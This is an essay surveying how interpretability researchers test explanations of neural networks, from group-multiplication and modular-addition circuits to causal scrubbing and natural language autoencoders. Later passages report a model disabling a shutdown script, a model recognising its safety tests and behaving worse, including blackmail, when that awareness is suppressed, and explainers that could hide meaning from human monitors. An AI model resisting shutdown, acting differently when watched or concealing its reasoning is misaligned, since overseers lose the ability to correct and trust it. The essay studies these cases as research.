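In mathematics, a group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them to give an element of the set. One element changes nothing when combined with another, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and in a longer chain the result is the same whichever neighbouring pair is combined first. The shuffles of three cards form a group. Starting from A B C, swapping the first two cards and then the last two gives B C A. Reversing the order of the swaps gives C A B, so order matters in this group.

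Five cards have 120 possible shuffles. The network takes two of them, a and b, as input, and its task is to identify the single shuffle ab that has the same effect as both combined. It has one hidden layer and outputs a score for each of the 120 possible answers.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network works with matrices, which are square tables of numbers. A representation of a group gives each element a matrix, in such a way that multiplying two matrices yields the matrix of the combined element. For the hours on a clock, these matrices can be rotations. Three hours is a turn of 90° and four hours is a turn of 120°, and multiplying their matrices gives a turn of 210°, or seven hours. The shuffles of five cards have several representations, including one that uses 4 × 4 matrices. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network does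 the following:

1. It looks up the matrices for a and b.
2. It multiplies them, which gives the matrix for ab.
3. For each possible answer c, it multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is largest when c is ab.

The totals from two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. Keeping only that part of the scores lowered the network's error on new inputs by 70%. Chughtai and colleagues also found the entries of the matrices in the network's weights and activations.

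Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design and disagreed with the earlier account of the algorithm. A coset is the set you get by following every member of a smaller group inside the group with the same further member. For example, the shuffles that leave the first card in place form a smaller group. Following each of them with a swap of the first and fifth places gives a coset containing every shuffle that moves the first card to fifth place.

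In their account, a neuron can test for this coset by adding two numbers. The first depends on where a sends the first card, and is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for places one to five. The second depends on which place b moves into fifth, and is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. The sum is zero only when the two places match, which means that ab moves the first card to fifth place. For example, if a moves the first card to second place and b moves the second card to fifth, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. The neuron is active only when the sum is positive, so its activity rules this coset out. A partner neuron with the signs reversed is active only when the sum is negative. Together, the 25 combinations of starting and finishing place identify the shuffle.

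The vast majority of neurons did take almost exactly the same value throughout each coset of some smaller group. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks. The representation account doesn't predict the pattern. Stander and colleagues also looked for matrix multiplication and found none, apart from a simple circuit that multiplies 1s and −1s to track whether a shuffle is odd or even. They proved that the scores would match Chughtai's totals even if the network were only counting the cosets that ab and c have in common, so that match, the most striking evidence for matrices, can't distinguish between the two accounts.

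### An account that covers both

Stander and colleagues had also tested their explanation by interfering with the networks. For example, reversing the sign of one input's contribution destroyed accuracy, but reversing both did no harm. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these experiments on networks that add numbers modulo 53, where the count returns to 0 after 52. Because 53 is prime, this group contains no smaller groups that could supply useful cosets. The interventions still had the same kind of effect, so by Mayo's criterion they were a weak test of the coset explanation.

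Wu and colleagues found gaps in both accounts. Chughtai's team had treated the neurons' multiplication as a black box. Stander's team hadn't explained why each neuron draws on only one representation. Their description also fits many different sets of weights, including some that give wrong answers.

In the new explanation, the network uses five evenly spaced directions in a four-dimensional space. The 4 × 4 matrix for a shuffle rearranges these directions just as the shuffle rearranges the cards. Each neuron depends on a pair of directions, and the full circuit needs neurons for all 25 pairs. The coset pattern arises because a direction does not change under any shuffle that leaves its card in place, and the link to a single representation arises because the directions belong to the 4 × 4 matrices. Both earlier teams had therefore described individual neurons correctly, but neither had worked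 out how the neurons combine.

This is more than a compromise, because it also explains why networks learn the shuffles' second representation with 4 × 4 matrices much less often, which had puzzled Chughtai's team. Wu and colleagues point out that this representation's smallest set of directions has ten members instead of five, so a full circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25. They found their circuit by examining weights, without using data on how often networks learn each representation, so the difference in frequency counts as a novel prediction in Worrall's sense.

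### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations using compact proofs, a method from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues' *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The method turns an explanation into a proof that the network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly. Trying every input proves the exact share, but a researcher who understands the network should be able to prove nearly as high a share with far less calculation. An explanation is better the closer the proven share is to the true accuracy and the less calculation the proof needs.

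Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These transformers have one attention head, which attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. It pays about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the next smaller one. Here are three of the 102 kinds of proof they wrote:

| What the proof uses | Calculation steps | Accuracy proved (average) |
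|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it tries every input | about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| The separate paths through the network | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also what the attention head does | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The shortest proof guarantees the least because the explanation isn't quite exact, and a proof has to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

Wu's proof for the card-shuffling networks has four steps:

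1. Build an idealised copy of the network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the copy scores the right answer above the runner-up. The copy is so symmetrical that one run settles this for all 14,400 inputs.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the copy's.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the difference in step 3.

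Suppose the copy prefers the right answer by 10 points. If the real network's margin can differ from the copy's by at most 6, the real network must get that input right. If the margins could differ by 12, the proof doesn't guarantee a right answer for that input, though the network may well give one.

A false explanation can't raise the accuracy bound in a compact proof above the model's true accuracy, because the proof checks the explanation against the actual weights. Protective patches help little, since "some other component also contributes" gives the proof nothing to calculate with, and a list of exceptions makes the proof longer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe compact proofs as a way to assess accuracy and simplicity together, which is also the aim of their hard-to-vary score.

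Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the shuffles of five cards. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average, and the proof based on their explanation took 0.75 seconds. That proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for roughly half. The average guarantee was 50.4%. The proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network, and they couldn't get a useful guarantee from the representation account either.

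A good guarantee supports an explanation more strongly than a bad one counts against it. Wu's team wrote both the coset proof and their own, and they admit that the coset proof may make unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions. A supporter of cosets might write a better one.

When Wu and colleagues inspected the weights, they found that 45 of the 100 networks didn't fit their explanation, either because some of the 25 pairs were missing or because the neurons didn't measure the directions consistently. Among the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Setting the 45 aside would be a protective patch if a poor score were the only reason, but the faults are visible in the weights, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand these networks. All 100 networks show both the coset pattern and the link to representations, so even together, the two earlier descriptions aren't enough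 to explain how a network gets its answers.

An undated forum post by a first-time researcher, *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, compares the two older accounts on a pair of groups with 104 elements each. The author could read cosets from the networks' activations, but no better than the learned representations would predict. This agrees with Wu's view that the two patterns occur together. However, the test covered only normal subgroups, while the circuits Stander's team described rely mainly on subgroups that aren't normal, so the main coset mechanism went untested. The post also reports, but does not explain, a difference between the two groups that was the opposite of what the author predicted.

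### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have also disagreed about how networks do addition on a clock face, which is another group operation. In 2023, Neel Nanda and others found that a small transformer places numbers around a circle and adds their angles. To add 3 hours to 10 o'clock, it would add 90° to 300°. The result, 390°, is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

A network stores an angle x as two coordinates, cos x and sin x, so adding angles requires multiplication:

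cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 300° and 90°, this gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, which is the cosine of 30°. A similar formula gives the sine. Attention can do this multiplication because it scales the information it moves by a weight that also depends on the input.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks whose attention is fixed and can't multiply in this way. They found what they call the pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The midpoint is at 15° for 10 and 3, also at 15° for 0 and 1, and directly opposite, at 195°, for 6 and 7. All these pairs add up to 1 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The network only has to work out which line a midpoint is on, much like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

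This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. On a clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint but different answers. The pizza algorithm therefore multiplies its score for the right answer by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. It is 0.97 for 0 and 1, 0.26 for 10 and 3, and 0 for 1 and 7. The clock algorithm has no such factor, so the two explanations make different predictions.

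Zhong and colleagues checked these predictions on networks that add modulo 59. When they kept only one circle in a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. They also measured how little the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher values mean less dependence. The result was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. Using several circles with the numbers in different orders makes up for this weakness. The network with fixed attention got 32.8% of sums right with only its main circle and 91.4% with three.

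The pizza account did not explain how the neurons double the midpoint's angle to get the answer's angle. Zhong's team had confirmed that they do, but only by trying every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains that the neurons do this by numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up many strips, with each neuron supplying one strip.

### Does one algorithm cover both?

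McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and the answer is the number that all the cosets have in common.

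This can't work exactly for a prime such as 59, which has no smaller factors. The researchers first expected networks to use exact cosets, but found that they often didn't. They then widened the idea to approximate cosets, which are runs of neighbouring numbers on a circle. Each circle narrows the answer down to a run, and several circles together leave one number.

The approximate coset description still excludes almost all sets of numbers. With 59 numbers, fewer than 100,000 of the more than 10¹⁷ possible sets are such runs. But any neuron whose response rises and falls once around the circle is active on a run, and earlier researchers knew that neurons in these networks respond this way. So calling the runs approximate cosets doesn't by itself add a prediction about the neurons.

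McCracken and colleagues also predict that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, and the number of circles closely followed a logarithmic curve. This result is real, but it supports the unification less than it seems to. Their proof assumes only that the scores are a sum of waves from randomly chosen circles, and their formula for the scores is the same as the clock's, so a supporter of the clock algorithm could have made the same prediction.

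Their networks also preferred circles that give exact cosets when the modulus was 66, which does have smaller factors. That fits the coset idea better than it fits a plain sum of waves. But the researchers had noticed such a preference before they came up with approximate cosets, so it isn't a new success for the wider theory.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) proved a more specific claim. If each neuron adds one wave for each input, the points for all pairs of inputs should form either a flat disc, as in the pizza algorithm, when the two waves are always in step, or a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) when the waves are independent. The clock algorithm's bare circle shouldn't occur.

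They then downloaded two of Zhong's trained networks, one labelled a clock and the other a pizza. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation among the points for a single circle, and the points formed a disc. A different design, which keeps the two inputs separate, produced the torus. This version of the unification predicts more than its rivals, because a bare circle in the clock network would have refuted it.

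Some researchers still use the old distinction between clock and pizza algorithms. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) applied Zhong's distance measure to networks that add modulo 31. Every network scored between 0.976 and 0.990, well on the clock side. Adding the pizza formula's terms to the clock formula improved the fit to the networks' outputs barely more than adding noise would.

These findings may not conflict, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at what enters the first layer of neurons, while *Grokking Can Be Steered* looked at the final scores. A network could start with a disc and remove the effect of distance later. If so, "clock" and "pizza" are still useful names for patterns in the output, but a "clock" network and a "pizza" network may begin the calculation the same way. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) adds that a network's random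 starting weights determine which circles it ends up with, so networks with different circles can still use the same method.

The wider conjecture is that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group. McCracken, Wei and colleagues found them in networks trained on dihedral groups, which describe the rotations and reflections of regular polygons (*The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*). This extends the pattern to another family of groups. But in Wu's experiments, some networks showed the coset pattern clearly and still remained unexplained, so the dihedral networks also need an account of how their neurons combine.

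### Proofs for larger models

All the compact proofs described here are for networks with a single layer of attention or neurons. Gross and colleagues identify leftover noise, the small effects of each part of a network that no explanation covers, as a major obstacle to extending these proofs further. If nobody knows how these effects combine, the proof has to assume the worst combination, and over many parts it can end up guaranteeing nothing even when the real noise is slight.

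Another obstacle is the work these proofs take. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reported in June that researchers still wrote them by hand, which it called the key bottleneck for larger models. It proposes starting from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose latents span several layers, but leaves the formal proof for later work. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead searches for circuits automatically, using software that can prove how a circuit behaves over a whole range of inputs, but that software can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

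Compact proofs also need a precise definition of success. Finding the largest of four numbers has one, as does computing the product of two shuffles. To prove something similar about a language model's honesty, researchers would first have to define honesty precisely enough for a program to check every answer.

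## Testing an explanation on new cases

Nobody can yet write a compact proof for a full-sized language model, so researchers have to test their explanations of these models by experiment. This means trying a repaired explanation on new cases, such as a different combination of activations, a mistake the model makes, or an unfamiliar kind of text.

### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

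A claim that part of a network checks for one thing implies that the part ignores everything else. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests this implication. The researchers write an explanation as a diagram of simple steps and match each step to a part of the network. A program then replaces each part's activation with one from another input, chosen at random from those that give the same result at that step. For parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant, the replacement can come from any input. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

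Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to say whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and nothing uses the third number. Compare the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4):

- 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, so the program may swap A's activations.
- 6 is greater than 3 but 0 isn't, so it may not swap B's.
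- The answer is "yes" for both inputs, so it may swap D's.

Now suppose the explanation swaps the roles of A and B. The network receives (0, 6, 5), for which the answer is "yes". The program takes A's activation from (1, 2, 4), because 0 and 1 are both too small, and B's from (2, 9, 1), because 6 and 9 are both large enough. But A really checks the second number, which is 2, and B checks the first, which is also 2. Neither finds a number greater than 3, so the network wrongly answers "no". Enough errors like this will lower the network's score and show that the explanation is wrong.

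The researchers tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. On their scale, 100% means the network does as well as it did before the swaps, and 0% is its score when the correct answers are shuffled. They had one claim about which heads matter and two more about how those heads get their information. Testing the first claim with one of the other two gave 88%, testing it with the other gave 84%, and testing all three together gave 72%. More detailed claims usually score lower because they allow more swaps.

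The researchers also tested an explanation of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what came next the first time. The simplest version kept only 35% of the performance. They then revised the explanation to let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and use more information from the first layer, and they added special cases for three first-layer heads. This version kept 86%.

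That rise does not confirm the repair, because each of these changes let more information through, which usually raises the score. In the extreme case, an explanation on which everything matters permits no swaps, so it scores 100% but is uninformative. Researchers could instead test the claim about three tokens on new text. If the claim is true, the head should, for example, respond more strongly when three tokens match than when only the last one does.

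Causal scrubbing can also pass a false explanation. If the first number in every available input is either below 3 or above 6, "greater than 3" and "greater than 6" sort the inputs identically, so both explanations allow the same swaps. An explanation may also score too well because it omits heads that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Redwood Research suggested letting an opponent add whatever detail would change the score most.

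One of the researchers later wrote that his biggest regret was thinking he knew what the percentages meant. He couldn't say whether a middling score meant an explanation was mostly right or basically wrong. The poor scores helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research a few months later. Few others adopted the method, partly, he thought, because "it makes your explanations look bad".

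### The model's own mistakes

GPT-2 small nearly always picks the right name in sentences about Mary and John, so any circuit that also picks the right name will agree with it nearly all the time. Average performance can hide disagreement on the sentences the model gets wrong, so Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) looked at those separately in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*.

They generated 100,000 test sentences and found 884 on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name. They then ran several circuits alone, replacing everything outside each circuit with averages, and counted how often the circuit chose the same name as the full model. They used the circuit that Wang's group had worked out by hand and others from three automatic search methods:

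| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worked out by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce an error gives the right answer. A trivial program that always gave the right name would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. Three of the four circuits are closer to that program than to GPT-2 small. The hand-made circuit reproduces 95.6% of the model's performance by the usual faithfulness score.

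The size of the gap varies between tasks. In a second task, a small transformer predicts the next argument in a Python function's documentation, and one automatically found circuit matched slightly more of the model's errors (69.4%) than of its correct answers (65.6%). On hard multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 1% of the connections in Gemma-2 2B matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers and 54.4% of its errors. Errors made up 38.4% of the examples used to find that circuit, so a shortage of errors can't fully explain the gap.

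Zhang and colleagues also considered that models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and that any small disturbance can tip a near-tie. They compared errors with correct answers that were equally close to a tie. In one test on Llama-3.1 8B, agreement on correct answers then dropped from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors, so near-ties explained the gap there. Near-ties don't explain the gap for the sentences about names, where every circuit still did worse on errors.

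#### Is it fair to ask a circuit for errors?

A defender could reply that the circuit was meant only to explain how the model finds the right name. On this view, the mistakes come from unrelated parts of the network that sometimes interfere, and a circuit is supposed to leave those parts out. This reply is reasonable if the defender stated the limit beforehand, though she then can't use the circuit to find out why the model fails. If she added the limit after seeing the 15.2%, she has protected the explanation by narrowing what it covers.

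The reply also implies that the causes of the errors are separate from the circuit, which researchers can check. To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 ways of restoring a missing head at a particular position, and added 63 of them to the hand-made circuit. On 26,000 new sentences, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on errors to between 17% and 41%, and biasing the circuit towards the wrong name raised it to 20%.

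The restored heads act mostly through the original circuit. When the researchers fed the altered signal from the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, into the old circuit, that circuit made 120 of the 137 newly recovered errors. The same heads therefore produce right and wrong answers depending on their input, so competence and interference are less clearly separate than the defence requires.

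Part of what the added parts receive comes from the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the information about the object with information from a matching sentence that said "gave a snack to" instead of "gave a bone to", the circuit chose the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. The original explanation gave no reason to expect the object to affect the choice of name. The researchers don't know which property of the object matters, and they traced only errors that the larger circuit had corrected. But the additions passed the test on new sentences and did better than random additions, so they are a genuine finding about this model, even though they add 63 parts to the circuit.

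### Unfamiliar kinds of input

New sentences made from the same templates are still a fairly easy test. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) asked whether a simplified account of a network still works on different kinds of input.

They trained small transformers on strings containing 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To supply the right closing bracket, the models had to find the most recent bracket that was still open. They then simplified the attention head that finds this bracket, for example by keeping only four of the 32 dimensions it uses to compare positions. Researchers often do something similar when they plot a head's activations in two or three dimensions and describe the pattern they see.

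The simplified model matched the original's answers nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, it often gave different answers, though the original was still almost perfectly accurate. The simplified model seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original used on harder strings.

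Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. It made the head attend only to the position with the highest attention weight, and it did slightly better than the original model on strings nested more than ten deep, where the original got about 75% right. Anyone who relied on this version would expect the real model to handle deep nesting better than it does.

The researchers found a similar gap in models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one copying head left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java code caused no such gap, so not every change of input is a hard test. The models were small, and the researchers simplified one part at a time.

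Friedman and colleagues cite a precedent in neuroscience. Researchers long studied the retina by showing it simple bars and grids. Those experiments could not have revealed that some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

Two explanations can also agree on all the old data but differ in a way that matters morally. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". Spanish requires a gender here, and the model used the masculine. A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine output. If the neuron detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from a profession, which looks like bias. If the neuron detects men, the model may just be expressing a gender already given in the text.

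Suppose that every doctor in the researcher's data is a man and every man is a doctor. The two readings then make the same predictions for every sentence she has, and causal scrubbing would pass both. She needs sentences with only one of the two properties, such as "The man is a nurse" and "The woman is a doctor", because exactly one reading predicts that the neuron will be active in each. Lee and colleagues mention "The doctor is the man", but that sentence has both properties, so both readings still predict activity.

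A failure on unfamiliar input doesn't always refute an explanation, because the model may use one mechanism for Java and another for PHP. But a researcher who answers every failure by adding "except in PHP" or the like is only listing exceptions. If she thinks there are two mechanisms, she should be able to describe the second one, or at least predict which other languages will trigger it.

### Explanations written in English

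Interpretability tools increasingly describe activations in ordinary sentences. An obvious test is to ask a reader who has only the description to make predictions from it. For SAE latents, the reader is usually another language model. It reads a description such as "words for ships" and excerpts with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, showed that the excerpts can reveal the answer. Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE latents, stores many of these tests. In genuine examples, its software marks only tokens on which the latent is strongly active. In false examples, it marks a fixed number of tokens, calculated in a way that produces a higher count. For GPT-2 small, false examples therefore average 3.6 marks and genuine ones 1.9.

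When genuine and false examples get equal weight, a rule that is given the number of marks in the false examples, and only counts marks, is right 96.9% of the time. The language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time. In Chen's preregistered test on 500 new latents, a rule that wasn't given the number scored 90.2%, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

The language models may not have been counting marks. When Chen removed the clue and retested one of them, its score stayed about the same. He also found no evidence that published rankings of SAEs are wrong. But a score of 84% doesn't by itself show that a description is good if a rule that ignores the description scores 97%.

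His remedy is to report the best such rule beside every score and to repeat the test with shuffled descriptions. On passages cut at random points, one scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the latents' real activity when given the right descriptions, and 0.013 when given descriptions of other latents. This difference is modest evidence that the descriptions carry information.

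#### What a swapped explanation can reveal

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, built a fuller version of this control. Their explanations came from AI research agents, which gave reasons why a planned experiment should work, so the results say nothing directly about the inside of a model. The design would carry over easily. A forecaster predicts the same result three times: from a plain description of the experiment, with the matching explanation added, and with an explanation borrowed from another case. Two differences then matter:

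gain over description = error with description only − error with matching explanation

gain from the match = error with borrowed explanation − error with matching explanation

The matching explanation should improve predictions over both the description alone and a borrowed explanation. If it improves only on the description alone, any explanation of that general type may help just as much. In 72 cases about predicting the toxicity of chemicals, the average errors were 0.0206 with the description alone, 0.0204 with the matching explanation and 0.0202 with a borrowed one. None of the group's studies confirmed a gain in accuracy.

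The explanations made the forecaster more consistent but not more accurate, which could easily mislead someone. When the forecaster repeated a prediction, its two answers differed 64.5% less with the matching explanation than with the description alone, and 59.1% less with a borrowed explanation. In a separate check, a researcher-written explanation of a known mechanism did reduce the forecaster's error, so it was able to use a good explanation.

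#### Identifying an activation without describing it

A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a few English phrases, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those phrases. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successfully rebuilding an activation from a text shows only that the text identifies the activation. A passport number identifies a person without describing her, and a false description can likewise identify an activation if both models use it consistently.

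*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that this worry is justified. Suppose the first model swaps "rabbit" and "mouse" in everything it writes, and the second swaps them back before rebuilding the activation. A human reader would be misled about which animal the activation represents, but every reconstruction score would stay the same, so no score, however high, can rule out such a swap.

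He then tested whether real explanations help a reader tell true from false. For each of nearly 200 conversations, he prepared a true account and rivals that changed one or two details. On his scale, 0% means the evidence helps no more than shuffled evidence, and 100% means a perfect ranking. When the task was only to pick out the right conversation, readers of the explanations for Qwen2.5-7B scored well over 50%. A language model choosing between the true account and its close rivals scored only 12% with the explanations for Qwen and about 25% with those for Gemma-3-12B. It scored 92% or more when given the conversation itself.

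This may seem unfair, since nobody needs an autoencoder to find out what a conversation says. Denamganaï therefore included a fact that the conversation doesn't settle: whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe could find this in the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce invented details by basing the training reward on the whole range of activations that would fit a text, instead of a single best guess. Invented details then increased less during training. The rabbit-and-mouse problem seems to remain, since a second model that knows about the swap could still undo it, but the group also checks directly whether the context supports each claim.

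Šekrst and Geld prefer tests that don't depend on the explanation being tested. Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They proposed that the model first works out "Texas". When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If their explanation had been wrong, there would have been little reason to expect that answer.

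The autoencoder's developers ran comparable experiments. In one, they edited an explanation to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, then converted the edit into a change in the activations, and the model's choices changed. They took this as evidence that the explanation had revealed what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may work like an extra instruction in the prompt. The result shows that the activation affects the choice, but the same result would occur if the activation encoded a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

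#### Predicting what a change to the prompt will do

An explanation of behaviour should also help people predict what the model would have done in slightly different circumstances. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a large collection of such cases from real conversations. In one, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script whose function took two numbers called "max" and "min". It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI agent renamed the numbers "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled it.

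The researchers gave a strong language model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the target model's behaviour. They then let it consult one of three tools that read the target model's activations: an SAE, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result held for two target models and predictors from three companies.

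These tools have helped researchers find hidden behaviours that others had deliberately trained into a model. Their descriptions may be true despite this result, since even a true description adds nothing if the predictor can already infer it from the conversation. But the descriptions rarely included the causal link that an explanation needs. The autoencoder's text usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but it explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

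### Why usefulness isn't enough

Some researchers prefer to judge an explanation by what people can do with it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Neel Nanda's team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now measures its work on proxy tasks, concrete problems in today's models that resemble those the team expects in future ones.

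The team's experience with SAEs explains the change. In 2024 it spent much of its time improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations from a few latents. The scores went up, but nobody could say what a given score meant for understanding a model. The team learned more from testing a prediction that could fail. If SAE latents are cleaner units than raw activations, a classifier built from a few of them should perform better on unfamiliar data. In the team's tests, these classifiers mostly did not perform better.

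Proxy tasks can also test an explanation of a single behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. One explanation was self-preservation. After reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. If so, a clearer prompt should stop the behaviour. When they wrote that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

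That example works well because the two explanations led to different expectations. Many useful results don't separate explanations in this way. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it often recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This result helps anyone deciding how far to trust the original tests, but it doesn't establish that the direction is the model's awareness of being tested. Google DeepMind warns that side effects of such an intervention are hard to rule out, and reports that subtracting several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone more often.

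The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise treats successful steering as evidence of influence, not as an explanation of the mechanism. The best part of a network to edit can differ from the part where a mechanism is found. Hase and colleagues, cited in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), found that the layer where a tracing method locates a fact doesn't predict which layer is best for editing it.

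*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) compares two ways of correcting Qwen3-8B's mistakes in choosing between actions. One changes the model's activations, and the other adjusts the final scores of the options. The total benefit was nearly identical, even though adjusting the scores never touched the faulty mechanism. The total is therefore not enough to show that changing the activations repaired that mechanism. The two methods differed only in individual decisions, where seven cases ended in a third action that was also wrong.

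A method's usefulness is a good reason to keep using it, but only weak evidence for the explanation of why it works. It becomes stronger evidence when the explanation predicts a success that a simpler method wouldn't achieve.

### Choosing a test that separates two accounts

In the invented two-head circuit, the researcher removed heads A and B, saw little change, and proposed that head C is a backup. The best rival is that C was copying the name all along and A and B hardly matter. Here is what each account predicts:

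| Experiment | C is a backup | C was copying all along |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A and B | Little change | Little change |
| Remove A, B and C | Score collapses | Score collapses |
| Remove C alone | Little change | Score falls sharply |

Removing all three heads gives the most dramatic result, but both accounts predict it, so it can't help her choose between them. The less dramatic experiment in the last row can help her choose. Gong's group ran both experiments on the real backup heads in GPT-2 small. Removing the backups alone did little damage, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had been responsible for most of the model's performance.

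The rival hypothesis should be one that somebody might hold. An explanation can easily beat the hypothesis that a head does nothing, or that a description is random text. In the translation example, a researcher who compares "detects doctors" with "detects nothing" will get an impressive result even if the neuron detects men.

The researcher also needs to know that the test could have detected a difference. If the score varies by ten points between random sets of sentences, the test can't reliably detect a predicted difference of five points. Ning's group checked for this by including a case where they knew a good explanation should help. An interpretability researcher can try her test on a small network whose mechanism she already knows, as Bayat Makou's group did.

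A researcher who can adjust the strength of an intervention may keep increasing it until the model does what her account predicts. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) avoids this problem in a test of how models explain their own answers. Suppose a prompt contains one of two cues, and a direction in the activations is thought to carry that cue into the model's explanation. One intervention removes exactly what is present along that direction, which should move the explanation away from the original cue. The other inserts exactly the value that the model produces when the prompt contains the other cue, which should move the explanation towards that cue. Neither intervention has a strength setting, so the researcher can't increase it and try again if the explanation doesn't change.

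## Auditing a claim and the record behind it

A researcher who can't adjust the strength of an intervention can still run several different experiments and publish the one that worked. The finished paper presents the hypothesis before the result that confirms it, even if she thought of the hypothesis after seeing the result. An outsider needs dated records of what she assumed, predicted and ran to find out whether she repaired her explanation along the way.

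### Putting the assumptions on record

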